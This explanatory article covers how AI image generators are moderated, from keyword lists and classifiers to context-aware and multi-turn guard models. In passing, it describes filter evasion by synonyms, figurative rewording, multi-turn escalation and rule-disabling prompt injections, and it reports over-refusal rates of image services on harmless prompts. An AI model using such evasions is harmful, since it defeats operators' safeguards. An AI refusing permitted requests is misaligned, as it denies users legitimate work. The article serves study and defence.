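# Moderating AI image requests with context-aware and multi-turn methods

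## How image requests are checked

A text-to-image system makes or edits pictures from written requests, called prompts. It consists of a generator, the model that produces the picture, and checks that block prompts and pictures that break the operator's rules. People make about 4 billion pictures a week with OpenAI's models alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), so software has to make nearly all of the blocking decisions.

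The simplest checks assess one prompt or picture at a time, by its words or a numerical score. Context-aware moderation also considers what the request means, the people and setting it depicts, any attached pictures and the policy that applies. Multi-turn moderation evaluates the latest message together with the rest of the conversation so far.

Operators forbid different but overlapping kinds of content. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares the usage policies of four image generators and three large technology companies and sorts the restricted content into six categories: pornography, violence, disturbing material, illegal activities, copyright infringement and politically sensitive content. According to the paper, the first four offend users, copyright infringement exposes the company to legal liability, and political content stirs public controversy. OpenAI's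 *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety document for a model released in September 2026, uses different categories. It has separate headings for hate, extremism, self-harm and abuse, and groups together other content, including religious figures and compromising fabrications of real people. Sexual images of children are a special case because possessing them is itself a crime in most places, as Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues note in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (2026).

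### From prompt to picture

Many image generators combine a text encoder with a diffusion model. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) takes this design as its starting point. The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar embeddings. The diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, using the embeddings to produce a picture that fits the text.

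The diffusion model receives the prompt only as numbers, so two prompts that share almost no words can produce much the same picture. This is a problem for any check that relies on a list of words.

Some newer image generators are autoregressive, meaning they produce their output piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before it, as a chatbot does when it writes a sentence. OpenAI's earlier image model, DALL·E, used diffusion, but OpenAI (2025) described its successor, 4o image generation, as an autoregressive model built into ChatGPT.

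A one-shot generator handles each prompt separately. Conversational systems keep the earlier instructions, the pictures they have made and, in some cases, the user's own reference pictures, as Leng, Chu and colleagues explain in *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026). A turn is one user request and the system's reply, and a session is the ordered turns of a conversation, including all the pictures in them. OpenAI offers developers both kinds of system. Its *Image generation* guide describes one interface that takes a prompt and returns a new or edited picture, and another that accepts and returns pictures during a conversation, so that a user can refine a result over several rounds.

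A check on a conversational image generator needs the earlier conversation as well as the latest message. The generator can use the history to follow "Now make the second one older", while a check that receives only that sentence has almost no information about the image requested. Services store the history in different ways, but wherever the generator has it and the check does not, the check evaluates a different request from the one the generator will carry out.

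### One request, three checkpoints

OpenAI's *Image generation* documentation includes sample code that generates an image of a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. Suppose a user requests this image and attaches a photo of her own cat as a reference for the tabby.

The first check covers the prompt, before any image is generated. The prompt contains no forbidden words, and a classifier would score it close to zero, so it passes. There may be a second text to check, because conversational systems often rewrite a request before drawing it. In the rewritten version that OpenAI prints for a request like this one, the otter is wearing the scarf, both animals are "cute and friendly", and the style is warm. The original wording didn't specify who had the scarf. The change is trivial here, but the text that reaches the generator can differ in content from what the user wrote.

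Uploaded photos go through the second checkpoint. One common test is hash matching, which compares a picture with digital fingerprints of illegal images that investigators have already verified. It can find only known material, so services pair it with classifiers that estimate whether a new picture is of the same kind. A check may also need to consider the photo and the prompt together. A portrait of a stranger is harmless, and so are many instructions to change someone's clothes, but the combination may not be.

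At the third checkpoint, a classifier or a vision-language model can check the finished picture before the user gets it. A vision-language model takes pictures and text together and answers in text. This check is useful even when the prompt was clean, because the generator fills in whatever the prompt left out, such as faces, clothing, background and sometimes lettering. If the picture fails, the operator withholds it but has already paid to generate it. The cat and the otter pass, so the user sees them. OpenAI's current service runs checks at all three points.

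Researchers are also trying a fourth place for checks, during image generation. Many diffusion models compute each step with and without the prompt, and use the difference to push the image toward the prompt. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026) describes a method that summarizes this difference at a few early steps and feeds it to a simple linear classifier. The operator can then stop an unsafe image partway through generation without decoding it.

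### How a check reaches a decision

A keyword filter, the easiest check to understand, blocks any prompt that contains a word or phrase on a list. It takes almost no computation, and an operator can always tell which word caused a block. Its accuracy depends on the user's choice of words. Liu and colleagues tested such a filter on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, so guessing would have scored 50%. The filter classified 80.5% of prompts correctly when the harmful ones were generated around a concept on the list, but only 54.9% when a language model had replaced that concept with a synonym.

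An embedding-based classifier keeps the list but compares meanings instead of spellings. In the version that Liu and colleagues built, the list holds unsafe concepts such as "murder", each already converted into an embedding. When a prompt arrives, the system converts it too and measures the cosine distance between the two lists of numbers:

$$D(a,b) = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

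The distance is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The system blocks the prompt if its distance to any listed concept falls below a set threshold. In an invented example with a threshold of 0.4, the system would block a prompt at distance 0.15 from "murder" and allow one whose nearest listed concept is at distance 0.8.

Off-the-shelf embeddings are poor at detecting listed concepts in a prompt, because the other words obscure the one that matters. A plain comparison using a standard encoder was only 62.8% accurate, even on prompts that named the concept explicitly. Liu and colleagues trained a small extra layer to give more weight to the words relevant to each concept. They trained it on pairs of similar prompts, one harmful ("a man gets murdered") and one harmless ("a man gets kissed"). Accuracy rose to 86.8% on explicit wording and 82.8% on synonyms.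 Without the harmless prompts in training, the system's ability to separate harmful synonyms from harmless prompts fell from 0.914 to 0.607, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With 578 concepts on the list, the check took about a millisecond per prompt, while generating a picture takes seconds. Operators can add concepts without retraining the system.

A later design, *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026), compares a prompt with whole groups of harmless and harmful concepts rather than with one concept at a time. Its authors expect this to give steadier results.

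A binary classifier does not need a list. Its developers train it on examples that people or other models have labeled safe or unsafe, and it learns to give a new prompt or picture a score, usually between 0 and 1. Anything that scores at or above a threshold counts as unsafe. The input can be raw text, a picture or an embedding. *InGuard* (2026), for instance, averages the token embeddings of a prompt and passes the result to a small neural network that scores it separately for pornography, gore and protected intellectual property. It blocks prompts whose pornography or gore score reaches a threshold, which varies by generator. Without a list to update, developers generally have to collect new examples and retrain the classifier to cover a new kind of content.

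### What a threshold does

Services often set the threshold for flagging an image somewhere other than 0.5, even though the scores look like probabilities. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a user described a picture that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged for violence at a score of 0.35. The user asked how to stop losing acceptable pictures that happened to include a weapon or a skull.

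The table lists ten invented pictures that a classifier has scored for violence. The middle column gives the right answer for each one under the service's policy.

| Picture | Allowed? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cat hugging an otter | Yes | 0.02 |
| Birthday party | Yes | 0.05 |
| Swords in a museum case | Yes | 0.12 |
| Skull on a pirate flag | Yes | 0.31 |
| Dead body, half in shadow | No | 0.38 |
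| Surgeon operating, for a textbook | Yes | 0.44 |
| Gory wound in cartoon style | No | 0.57 |
| Actor in stage blood | Yes | 0.63 |
| Graphic battlefield injuries | No | 0.82 |
| Mutilated body | No | 0.95 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the check blocks three of the four forbidden pictures and wrongly blocks the actor. At 0.3, it blocks all four, but it also blocks half of the acceptable pictures, now including the pirate flag and the surgeon. At 0.7, it allows every acceptable picture and two forbidden ones.

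No threshold gets all ten right, because the surgeon scores higher than the half-hidden body. Moving the threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other. Eliminating both requires a score that reflects why there is blood in the picture, which is the main argument for considering context.

Where to set the threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A service might reasonably accept many false alarms to catch sexual images of children and very few to catch cartoon violence. It can also set two thresholds, blocking cases that score above the higher one and sending those between the two to a human reviewer. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that developers should publish how well their classifiers perform because other organizations need the figures to decide where to set thresholds and when to bring in human reviewers.

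### Measuring the errors

Suppose that a service receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and that its check produces these invented counts:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 90 | 198 |
| Allowed | 10 | 9,702 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the check catches, which in the table is 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 90 of 288, or about 31%. Microsoft illustrates precision with a classifier that labels 100 pictures as dogs and is right about 99 of them, or 99%.

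When harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, a check with 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate is wrong about more than two thirds of the requests it blocks. Better checks have the same problem. Leng and colleagues report a monitor for hateful picture stories with 97.3% recall and a 1.82% false-positive rate, on a test with as many harmless sessions as hateful ones. If one session in a thousand were hateful, those rates would give a precision of about 5%. Precision in practice would probably be higher, because Leng and colleagues made their harmless sessions resemble the hateful ones, and ordinary traffic should be easier to tell apart. But precision on a balanced test is still a poor guide to precision on a live service, where harmful requests are much rarer.

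An overall recall figure can also hide large differences between groups. Rodriguez and colleagues report that, in published results, OpenAI's classifier for child sexual abuse material flagged about 61% of such images when the child was tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported.

Attack success rate is the share of deliberate attempts that end in a prohibited picture, so it measures the whole system, including the generator. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) shows how it differs from recall. OpenAI ran 3,112 prompts designed to produce violations, and an automated grader judged that 685 of the resulting pictures were prohibited. The checks caught 658 of those, a recall of 96.1%. The 27 they missed were 3.9% of the prohibited pictures but only 0.9% of the attempts, because most attempts never produced a prohibited picture. A low attack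 success rate can therefore come from good checks or from a generator that tends to steer bad requests toward safe pictures.

Researchers count attempts in different ways. Zhang and colleagues use a "risk ratio", the share of harmful prompts for which at least one of two generated pictures shows the intended content. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older open generator, the ratio was 0.790 with no filter, 0.170 with a text classifier and 0.119 with a keyword filter. The keyword filter had an advantage, since the researchers wrote its word list specifically to cover the risks in their own test set. The ratios also don't include the harmless prompts that each filter would have blocked, so a filter that refused every request would have a ratio of zero.

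## What keyword lists and yes-or-no classifiers miss

The keyword filter that Zhang and colleagues tested did well partly because harmful prompts usually contain words that name the prohibited content. But users can also get a prohibited picture without naming it, sometimes by accident. They may describe the content indirectly, use a word or symbol with two meanings, or reach the picture through a series of small changes. A filter that judges one prompt or picture at a time lacks different information in each of these cases.

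### Indirect framing

Indirect framing means asking for prohibited content by description, implication or pretext without naming it. A service that forbids pictures of a copyrighted cartoon hero can add his name to a keyword list. But a user who describes his costume, hair and animal companion may still get much the same picture, because the generator has learned the character's appearance as well as his name. The filter can't detect this because it checks only the words of the request.

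Different filters fail on different kinds of indirect wording. Zhang and colleagues rewrote their risky prompts with five published attack methods and tested them against several filters. One method replaces risky words with invented ones that the generator still associates with the same content. It often got past the keyword list but did worst against a text classifier, because the embeddings of the rewritten prompts still captured the original meaning. The methods that did best against the text classifier used a language model to write figurative descriptions. Combining four filters helped, but some attacks still succeeded.

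A classifier can also miss undisguised content that it wasn't trained to find. With the original prompts, the text classifier cut the risk ratio from 0.741 to 0.028 for drug crimes, but only from 0.826 to 0.588 for cartoon characters. An image classifier built to detect sexual content cut the ratio from 0.976 to 0.172 for explicit pornography, but only from 0.846 to 0.816 for weapons and conflict.

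Existing commercial and research moderation tools do badly on prompts whose wording shows few signs of harm. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing It Before It Happens*, tested seven of them on 647 harmful prompts and 647 ordinary photo captions. The harmful prompts came from I2P, a public collection, and were not deliberately evasive. Accuracy ranged from 50.5% to 58.8%, where guessing would score 50%. Latent Guard, the embedding-based check that reached 86.8% on explicit wording in its developers' own test, scored 57.3%.

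OpenAI's moderation tool was 57.5% accurate, although its scores ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones fairly well (0.889, where 0.5 is chance). Its usual threshold was too high for the harmful prompts, so most of them passed. To catch 95% of them, the tool would have had to flag 44.5% of the photo captions as well.

These figures probably make the tools look worse than they are. When Zhang and colleagues generated pictures from the I2P collection, only 32% of the results were risky, so some of the prompts that the tools "missed" would have produced acceptable pictures. Yang and colleagues also compared the tools with their own detector, which they had trained on other prompts from the same two sources. But a prompt that only sometimes produces a harmful picture is still a problem for a text filter, because the words are the same either way.

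There is less evidence on image prompts in languages other than English. According to the literature review in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026), safety training centered on English often fails on harmful prompts that are translated, culturally specific or written in languages with little training data. The multilingual moderation models it lists, PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard, work mainly with text, so the finding may not fully apply to image requests.

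### Ambiguous cues

An ambiguous cue is a word, symbol or scene with both a harmless and a prohibited reading. The filter lacks the context needed to tell which reading applies, such as who the picture shows, where it will appear and who will see it. Unlike an indirect description, an ambiguous cue can remain ambiguous in the finished picture, so checking the output may not help.

Some cues change meaning from one country to another. In parts of East Asia, a particular ink color marks the names of the dead, so a friendly card with a living person's name in that color can look like a death omen. *CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) contains 10,709 prompts of this kind. Each describes an everyday scene that has a harmful meaning in one of six world regions. At least two documentary sources record that meaning, and a native speaker from the region confirmed it. The benchmark's 2,648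 control prompts describe content that readers anywhere would recognize as harmful.

A language model then scored every prompt from 0 to 10 for harm, once with a short description of the relevant region's history and customs and once without. The description raised the average score on the culture-specific prompts from 6.92 to 7.74 and made almost no difference on the controls. To check whether any regional description would raise the scores, Jang and colleagues also gave the model the wrong region's description. The East Asian prompts averaged 7.67 with the East Asian description, 7.45 with none and 7.16 with the European one, so only the relevant description helped, and the European one made the model less likely to recognize the harm.

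The filters supplied with five open image generators let through 96.3% of a sample of the culture-specific prompts. They also let through between 84% and 91% of the controls, so the first figure is weaker evidence of cultural blindness than it would be on its own. Llama Guard 4, a guard model from Meta (a separate model that judges text or pictures against a content policy), blocked 54.4% of the culture-specific prompts and 50.5% of the controls, so overall it did no worse on the culture-specific ones. However, it blocked only 37.1% of the religious prompts, where the harm often depends on a symbol alone, and this is stronger evidence of cultural blindness. Meta designed Llama Guard 4 to check chatbot conversations, which may explain part of its poor results on image prompts. All the prompts were in English, so the test doesn't measure any further difficulty with prompts in Hindi, Chinese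 or Arabic.

### Gradual escalation

Gradual escalation means reaching prohibited content through small changes, each acceptable on its own. Suppose a service forbids invented pictures that could pass for news photographs of a disaster. A user starts with a cartoon of a flooded street in a real town and makes it slightly more lifelike with each message. No message mentions deception, and the last one may ask only for softer light. A filter that checks only that last message has no information about what the picture shows.

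Checking the finished picture can catch some escalation across edits, because the picture contains the result of every earlier edit. An image classifier can catch a plainly prohibited final picture without knowing how the user got there. Escalation is harder to catch when the final picture is ambiguous, such as a realistic image of a flood, or when the meaning is spread over several pictures.

### Harmless requests that get blocked

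The missing information also causes filters and classifiers to block legitimate requests. A nurse who wants a leaflet on breast self-examination has to use words that appear on lists for sexual content. A history teacher's poster about Germany in the 1930s may need Nazi symbols. A keyword filter treats the poster like propaganda, and a classifier that has learned to associate the symbols with hate may do the same. An image classifier that responds to bare skin may block an art student's figure-drawing reference after it is generated, because the classifier can't take the picture's purpose into account.

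In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how often image services refuse harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Both DALL·E 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro refused a request for a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy buildings in the video game Minecraft. Across five services, average refusal rates ranged from 2.0% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 to 51.7% for DALL·E 3 as offered in ChatGPT. Google's Imagen 3 refused 68% of the harmless prompts related to sexual content. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and Cheng and colleagues selected prompts likely to provoke refusals, so ordinary users would have met far fewer refusals.

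Stable Diffusion refused few harmless requests, but it also refused only 3.0% of the harmful prompts, so its low figure doesn't indicate good judgment. In general, the services that avoided more harmful content also refused more harmless requests, with a rank correlation of 0.898 (1 would mean the two orderings matched exactly). This is the pattern to expect if services differ mainly in strictness.

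Changing a filter's strictness cannot correct every error, though. DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused 74% of harmless prompts about illegal activities and 67% of harmful ones, while FLUX1.1 Pro refused 72.5% and 58.4%. One of the refused prompts asked for a video game scene about drug smuggling, but its harmful counterpart, a realistic scene on the same subject, was allowed. A stricter threshold would still block the game scene, and a looser one would still allow the realistic scene.

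Users often have no way to find out why an image was blocked. In a post on Google's developer forum, *False Positive in Image Safety Filters*, an artist reports that Google's image model repeatedly blocked pictures based on his artwork, family portraits and photographs of a river estuary. He removed his signature in case the filter was detecting it as a copyright mark, but the blocks continued. This is one user's account, and something else in the pictures may have caused the blocks.

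### The limit on any single-turn check

Better training data can reduce many of these errors, but it cannot help when a harmless session and a harmful one end with the same words.

Suppose 1,000 sessions end with the request "Make it look like a real photograph." In 900 of them, the user is finishing a product design or a garden plan. In the other 100, the user is faking news pictures of a disaster. A fixed rule that receives only the last request has to treat all 1,000 sessions alike. Allowing the request misses the 100 harmful sessions, and blocking it stops the 900 harmless ones. A more accurate classifier would not help, because its input would be the same in every session.

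Blocking at random does not help either. If the rule blocks the request with probability $p$, the expected number of errors is

$$100(1-p) + 900p = 100 + 800p$$

This is lowest when $p$ is 0 (never blocking). The rule blocks the same share of harmful and harmless sessions whatever the value of $p$, so its recall equals its false-positive rate. Always blocking makes sense only if a missed harmful session does more than nine times as much damage as a wrongful block. A service may well decide that this is true for the worst kinds of content, but it would still be wrongly blocking all 900 harmless users.

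Suppose the check also records whether the user named a real town earlier in the conversation, and that 80 of the harmful sessions and 45 of the harmless ones do so. A rule that blocks only those sessions misses 20 harmful sessions and wrongly blocks 45 harmless ones, for a total of 65 errors. The best rule without this information makes 100.

A rule can also lack information other than earlier turns, such as where the picture will appear. Two users in different countries can send an identical prompt for one of the scenes in Jang and colleagues' collection, and a rule without that information must give both the same answer. Even a check that covers the whole conversation can't distinguish two sessions that match in everything it receives and differ only in what the users plan to do with the picture. More context reduces the number of such pairs, and asking the user a question can distinguish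 some of the rest.

### Why adding up scores does not work

An operator could keep the single-turn classifier and add up its scores over the session to catch conversations with many slightly suspicious turns, but long harmless sessions would also accumulate high totals because almost every turn scores above zero. The table shows three invented sessions. In the first, an illustrator works on a museum poster of a battle for 30 turns, of which 29 score 0.03 each and one scores 0.35. The second is a harmful escalation with scores of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.30. The third has the same four turns after 26 harmless ones that score 0.015 each.

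| Session | Turns | Sum | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum poster (harmless) | 30 | 1.22 | 0.041 | 0.35 |
| Short escalation (harmful) | 4 | 0.75 | 0.188 | 0.30 |
| Escalation after a long start (harmful) | 30 | 1.14 | 0.038 | 0.30 |

Any threshold on the sum that catches both harmful sessions also blocks the museum poster. Averaging removes the penalty for length, but the long harmless start then dilutes the escalation, and the poster again scores higher than one of the harmful sessions. Using the highest score is equivalent to the single-turn check.

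Some formulas treat each turn's score as a separate probability and calculate the chance that at least one turn is harmful. They assume that the classifier's mistakes are independent, which is unlikely within one conversation. A classifier that overestimates the harm in one picture of a battlefield will probably overestimate it in the next for the same reason, so over 30 turns the formula may count the same mistake 30 times.

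There is a deeper problem, which is that meaning is not additive. Imagine a service that makes staff badges and forbids any badge that combines one person's face with another person's name. The user uploads a face in one turn and gives a name in the next. Ana's face with Ana's name is fine, and so is Ben's face with Ben's name, but the two mismatched badges are forbidden. Let $f_A$ and $f_B$ be the scores for the two faces, $n_A$ and $n_B$ the scores for the names, and $T$ the threshold. To block both mismatches, the service needs

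$$f_A + n_B \ge T \quad \text{and} \quad f_B + n_A \ge T$$

so the four scores must total at least $2T$. To allow both correct badges, it needs

$$f_A + n_A < T \quad \text{and} \quad f_B + n_B < T$$

so the same four scores must total less than $2T$. No set of scores can do both, however well the developers train the classifier, because neither the face nor the name is suspicious and the offense lies in the combination.

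A running total of message scores also cannot go down. One user may ask the system to remove blood from a scene, while another asks it to add blood to a clean one. Their messages use similar words and may get similar totals, even though only the second user ends up with a bloody image. To tell the two sessions apart, a check has to work out how each message changes the picture.

### An audit of Google's Nano Banana

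*Safety Evaluation of Google's Gemini Nano Banana Image Model* (November 2025) describes a small audit of how a live service handled ambiguous prompts and gradual escalation. It covers eight test cases run through the ordinary web interface of Gemini, Google's chatbot. According to the abstract, 24 attempts produced 21 images, which two researchers rated independently. They judged 12 suggestive and seven explicit, leaving two safe. The abstract also reports that the system consistently refused direct requests for explicit content, but that escalation over several turns and repeated prompt injections (here, messages that claim to switch off the system's rules) overcame its safeguards.

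The abstract's totals do not match the paper's own account of the eight cases.

| | Abstract and summary table | Tables for the eight cases |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts or steps | 24 | 27 |
| Images | 21 | 19 |
| Safe | 2 | 3 |
| Suggestive | 12 | 10 |
| Explicit | 7 | 6 |

The summary table also attributes 12 suggestive images to 10 successful attempts, although the researchers say they allowed only one image per prompt. The discrepancies are small and don't change the general result, but they are a reason not to quote the figures as precise rates.

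Even if the figures agreed, they would not be meaningful rates. The researchers chose the cases to look for weaknesses and did not run them repeatedly, so the audit can show that a failure is possible but gives little idea of how often it happens. The finding that the system "consistently" blocked direct explicit requests rests on a single case with one prompt.

The audit is also weaker evidence about gradual escalation than its abstract implies. In the case designed to test escalation, the system made a series of small changes to a woman's clothing but did not produce nudity at the last step. Four of the resulting images were suggestive and none was explicit. If the policy allows swimwear and forbids nudity, the system stopped where it should have. The audit also cites a more direct test, a 2024 experiment in which Wang and colleagues split prohibited requests into a series of edits. This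 method got past the safeguards of four image services in over 60% of cases, compared with about 14% for single requests.

The audit's evidence on ambiguous cues is stronger. Four of the six explicit images in the case tables needed no prompt injection. They came from two sessions that began with the same one-word prompt, which has both an everyday and a sexual meaning. Both times the researchers tried the word, the system chose the sexual meaning without asking what they meant. The other two images followed prompt injections. The same kind of injection failed in a text-only chat, which suggests that the safeguards differed between the two modes, but the researchers could not see inside the system to find out why.

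The 12 suggestive images are the hardest to interpret. The researchers used that label for revealing clothing or sexual undertones without nudity, and they acknowledge that Google's rules generally allow bikinis. One case consists of four pictures of a woman in a bikini against different backgrounds, and the researchers counted all four as unsafe in their totals. In another post on Google's developer forum, *Nano Banana Pro*, a user complains that the filters on a related model block whole categories of clothing and have made it impossible to produce swimwear catalogs. A reviewer needs a written rule for when swimwear is acceptable before deciding whether such a picture is a moderation failure or a legitimate product photo.

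## Writing rules that depend on context

A workable rule on swimwear has to list the facts that make a picture acceptable, such as an adult model and a retail catalog. Even a check that receives the whole context needs this list, because it has no other way to identify which parts of the context matter. Social media companies already write such rules. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Moderator* that Facebook forbids pictures of dead bodies with visible internal organs, except in medical settings.

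### The facts that change a verdict

Most context-dependent rules use the same few facts: who the picture shows, whether that person is real and has consented, how old they look, the setting, the purpose and the audience. For example, a service might allow pictures of people drinking alcohol unless the person looks under 18, is a real person who has not consented, or is doing something that alcohol makes dangerous. It might also block these pictures if the user wants to deceive someone with them or is using the children's version of the app.

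A user asks for a picture of a woman drinking wine at a dinner party. Each row of the table changes the original request.

| Fact | Request | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | An invented woman in her forties | Allow |
| Identity | A colleague, from a photo the user uploads | Block |
| Consent | The same colleague, who has agreed to it | Allow |
| Apparent age | An invented girl who looks about 15 | Block |
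| Setting | The invented woman is driving a car | Block |
| Purpose | The user will present the picture as a real news photo | Block |
| Audience | The user is on the children's version | Block |

A keyword filter would treat all seven requests alike, because they all mention wine. The rule does better but is still incomplete. A road-safety charity might need a picture of a woman drinking at the wheel for a poster. Its purpose would be a reason to allow an image that the rule prohibits because of the setting, so the policy has to specify whether purpose or setting takes priority.

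A rule that depends on context also has to specify what to assume when a fact is missing. Age and setting are usually visible in the picture, and the operator knows which version of the app the user has. But the service has to rely on the user for information about consent and purpose, and the user may lie. The service might assume that a real person has not consented until the user confirms otherwise, and that the purpose is ordinary unless something in the request suggests deception.

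### Moderator

Moderator is an early system that lets an administrator write context-dependent rules for an image generator. To find out what the rules needed to cover, Wang and colleagues collected 153 problematic prompts from Reddit and the I2P collection. They compared the prompts with six social media platforms' guidelines and several countries' laws, and identified 24 kinds of content an operator might want to restrict, from bloody scenes to falsified history. They chose the prompts for variety, so the study doesn't show how common each kind is.

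Operators' needs varied widely. Of the six platforms, only YouTube explicitly prohibited content related to weapons. China treated content that threatened national unity as illegal, while the United States and Britain had no similar rule. The appropriate response also depended on the type of content. Most platforms completely banned images promoting terrorism, but tended to accept nudity if the publisher obscured it with a mosaic.

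The first version of Moderator's policy language had the form "moderate [content] when [context] unless [exceptions]", much like the alcohol rule. The researchers dropped the "unless" clause because lists of forbidden and permitted content easily came into conflict. They also merged content and context, which were hard to tell apart. In the final version, the administrator chooses whether to remove, replace or obscure something, and describes it by object, action and style. One of their examples is:

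```
REMOVE [obj: "Tom Hanks", act: "advertises McDonald"]
BECAUSE "likeness infringement/fraud&scams"
```

This policy targets only McDonald's advertisements that show Tom Hanks. Users can still make other pictures of him and other McDonald's advertisements. The last line gives the reason for the rule, since people may dispute it.

The language can express only some of the facts in the alcohol example. It can describe what a picture shows, but it has no field for consent or audience. An operator can instead prepare a separate generator for each audience, and the researchers suggest that parents could set policies for a child's phone.

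Moderator enforces a policy by changing the generator's weights, the numbers inside the model that determine what it draws. First, a language model expands the policy with synonyms, narrower examples and plain descriptions, so that it also covers indirect phrasing. The generator then produces about 120 pictures of the restricted content, and Moderator trains a copy of the generator on them, which makes the copy better at drawing that content. Subtracting the original weights from the copy's weights gives a "task vector". Moderator then subtracts this vector from the original weights, which weakens the generator's ability to draw the restricted content.

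If Moderator subtracted only the vector for Tom Hanks advertising McDonald's, the generator would also get worse at drawing Hanks and at drawing the advertisements. Moderator therefore computes separate vectors for Hanks ($\tau_A$), the advertising ($\tau_B$) and the combination ($\tau_{AB}$), and changes the original weights $\theta$ as follows:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + s(\tau_A + \tau_B - \tau_{AB})$$

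The number $s$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the change. Adding $\tau_A$ and $\tau_B$ compensates for the damage to the two separate abilities. Because the combination has its own term, the method can restrict the combination without restricting its parts. A sum of separate scores could not do this in the badge example.

The conversion takes up to 16 minutes for one version of Stable Diffusion and 30 for a larger one. After that, the rule needs no separate check for each request, which is useful if people run the generator on their own computers and could bypass a filter. But every change to the policy requires another conversion, and the quality of unrelated pictures fell as the researchers activated more policies.

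### Testing Moderator with people

Fourteen people, most with experience of moderating online communities, acted as administrators. Each wrote policies for four tasks and tested them on 20 prompts, half of them harmful. On average, they needed 2.29 versions and 2.11 minutes to write a policy that passed. But passing did not guarantee a good policy. One participant tried to stop pictures of Einstein making a rude gesture by replacing him with a bear. The policy passed every test, but the generator later turned other people into bears too.

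Another 32 people, who didn't know the policies, tried to produce restricted content with the original generator and with moderated versions. They had 15 attempts at each task. Everyone succeeded quickly with the original. With the moderated versions, 65% of users failed, and the rest needed 8.3 times more attempts on average. Some of those who succeeded described the content instead of naming it, or asked for something closely related.

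This is a substantial improvement, but about a third of users still succeeded. Users of a real service can make more than 15 attempts, and the participants earned only one extra dollar for success, so someone more determined might do better. The test is weak evidence about context-dependent rules in particular, because four of its six tasks restricted a single object or style, such as cats or cartoons.

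### Guard models that read the policy

Later systems mostly leave the generator unchanged and give a guard model the written policy along with the content it has to judge. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this approach with an ordinary classifier, which learns from labeled examples without receiving the policy. The operator of a guard model like gpt-oss-safeguard can change the rules by editing the policy text, without retraining. In *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), OpenAI released written policies for younger users for use with such models, so a developer can adapt the rules to a different audience by supplying a different document.

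Some guard models fall between the two designs. For example, an operator can exempt one of Llama Guard's 14 categories, but larger changes require retraining, according to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026).

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard accepts only text, although the company uses a related internal model to check generated images. Other guard models take images directly. *SafeVision* (2025) describes one that accepts new categories of harm in its instructions, without retraining. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (2026) can apply either standard categories or the operator's own policy. Its model card reports false-positive rates of 0.1% to 5.8% on three sets of harmless material, but it reports no test in which the policy changes.

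### Do they follow a changed policy?

A guard model can keep applying its old policy after it is given a new one. Piao and colleagues tested this with 62 pairs of pictures, each an unsafe picture and a version edited to remove the harmful detail. People labeled the pictures under five policies, from one that allowed every picture to one that forbade even a couple embracing.

Under the most permissive policy, the correct label for every picture was "safe". QwenGuard-7B, a guard model, labelled only 16.1% of the pictures correctly, while Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model with no special safety training, labelled 47.5% correctly. Llama Guard scored 100%, but it scored zero under three of the other four policies, which suggests that it labelled nearly everything safe under any policy. The researchers' own best model scored 54.2% on the permissive policy, so it also wrongly blocked many pictures.

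*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger test, with 265 pictures and 28 policies. Almost every picture is acceptable under some policies and forbidden under others. For instance, a policy for medical education might allow nudity in an anatomical picture, while a family-safe policy would not. The test pairs questions about the same picture that have opposite correct answers, and a model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both correctly.

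A model that always gives the same verdict on a picture scores zero on this "policy shift score", and one that guesses at random scores about 25. The table compares this score with F1, a standard measure that combines precision and recall. Both run from 0 to 100.

| Model | F1 | Policy shift score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 36.1 | 4.5 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
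| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner has a respectable F1 but does much worse than random guessing on the pairs, so it must be giving most pictures the same verdict under both policies. The general-purpose commercial models follow the policy better than the older specialized guards, and newer commercial models may do even better.

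PolicyShiftGuard is the researchers' own model, and much of its lead comes from training on similar pairs. The training penalizes the model unless it gives a picture a clearly higher "unsafe" score under the policy that forbids it than under the one that allows it. Without this penalty, the model's F1 fell to 59.2. The comparison somewhat favors PolicyShiftGuard because the researchers also designed the test. On policies unlike those in its training, its accuracy fell from 86.3% to 69.9%, while people reached 90%. All the policies were explicit, and most were in English.

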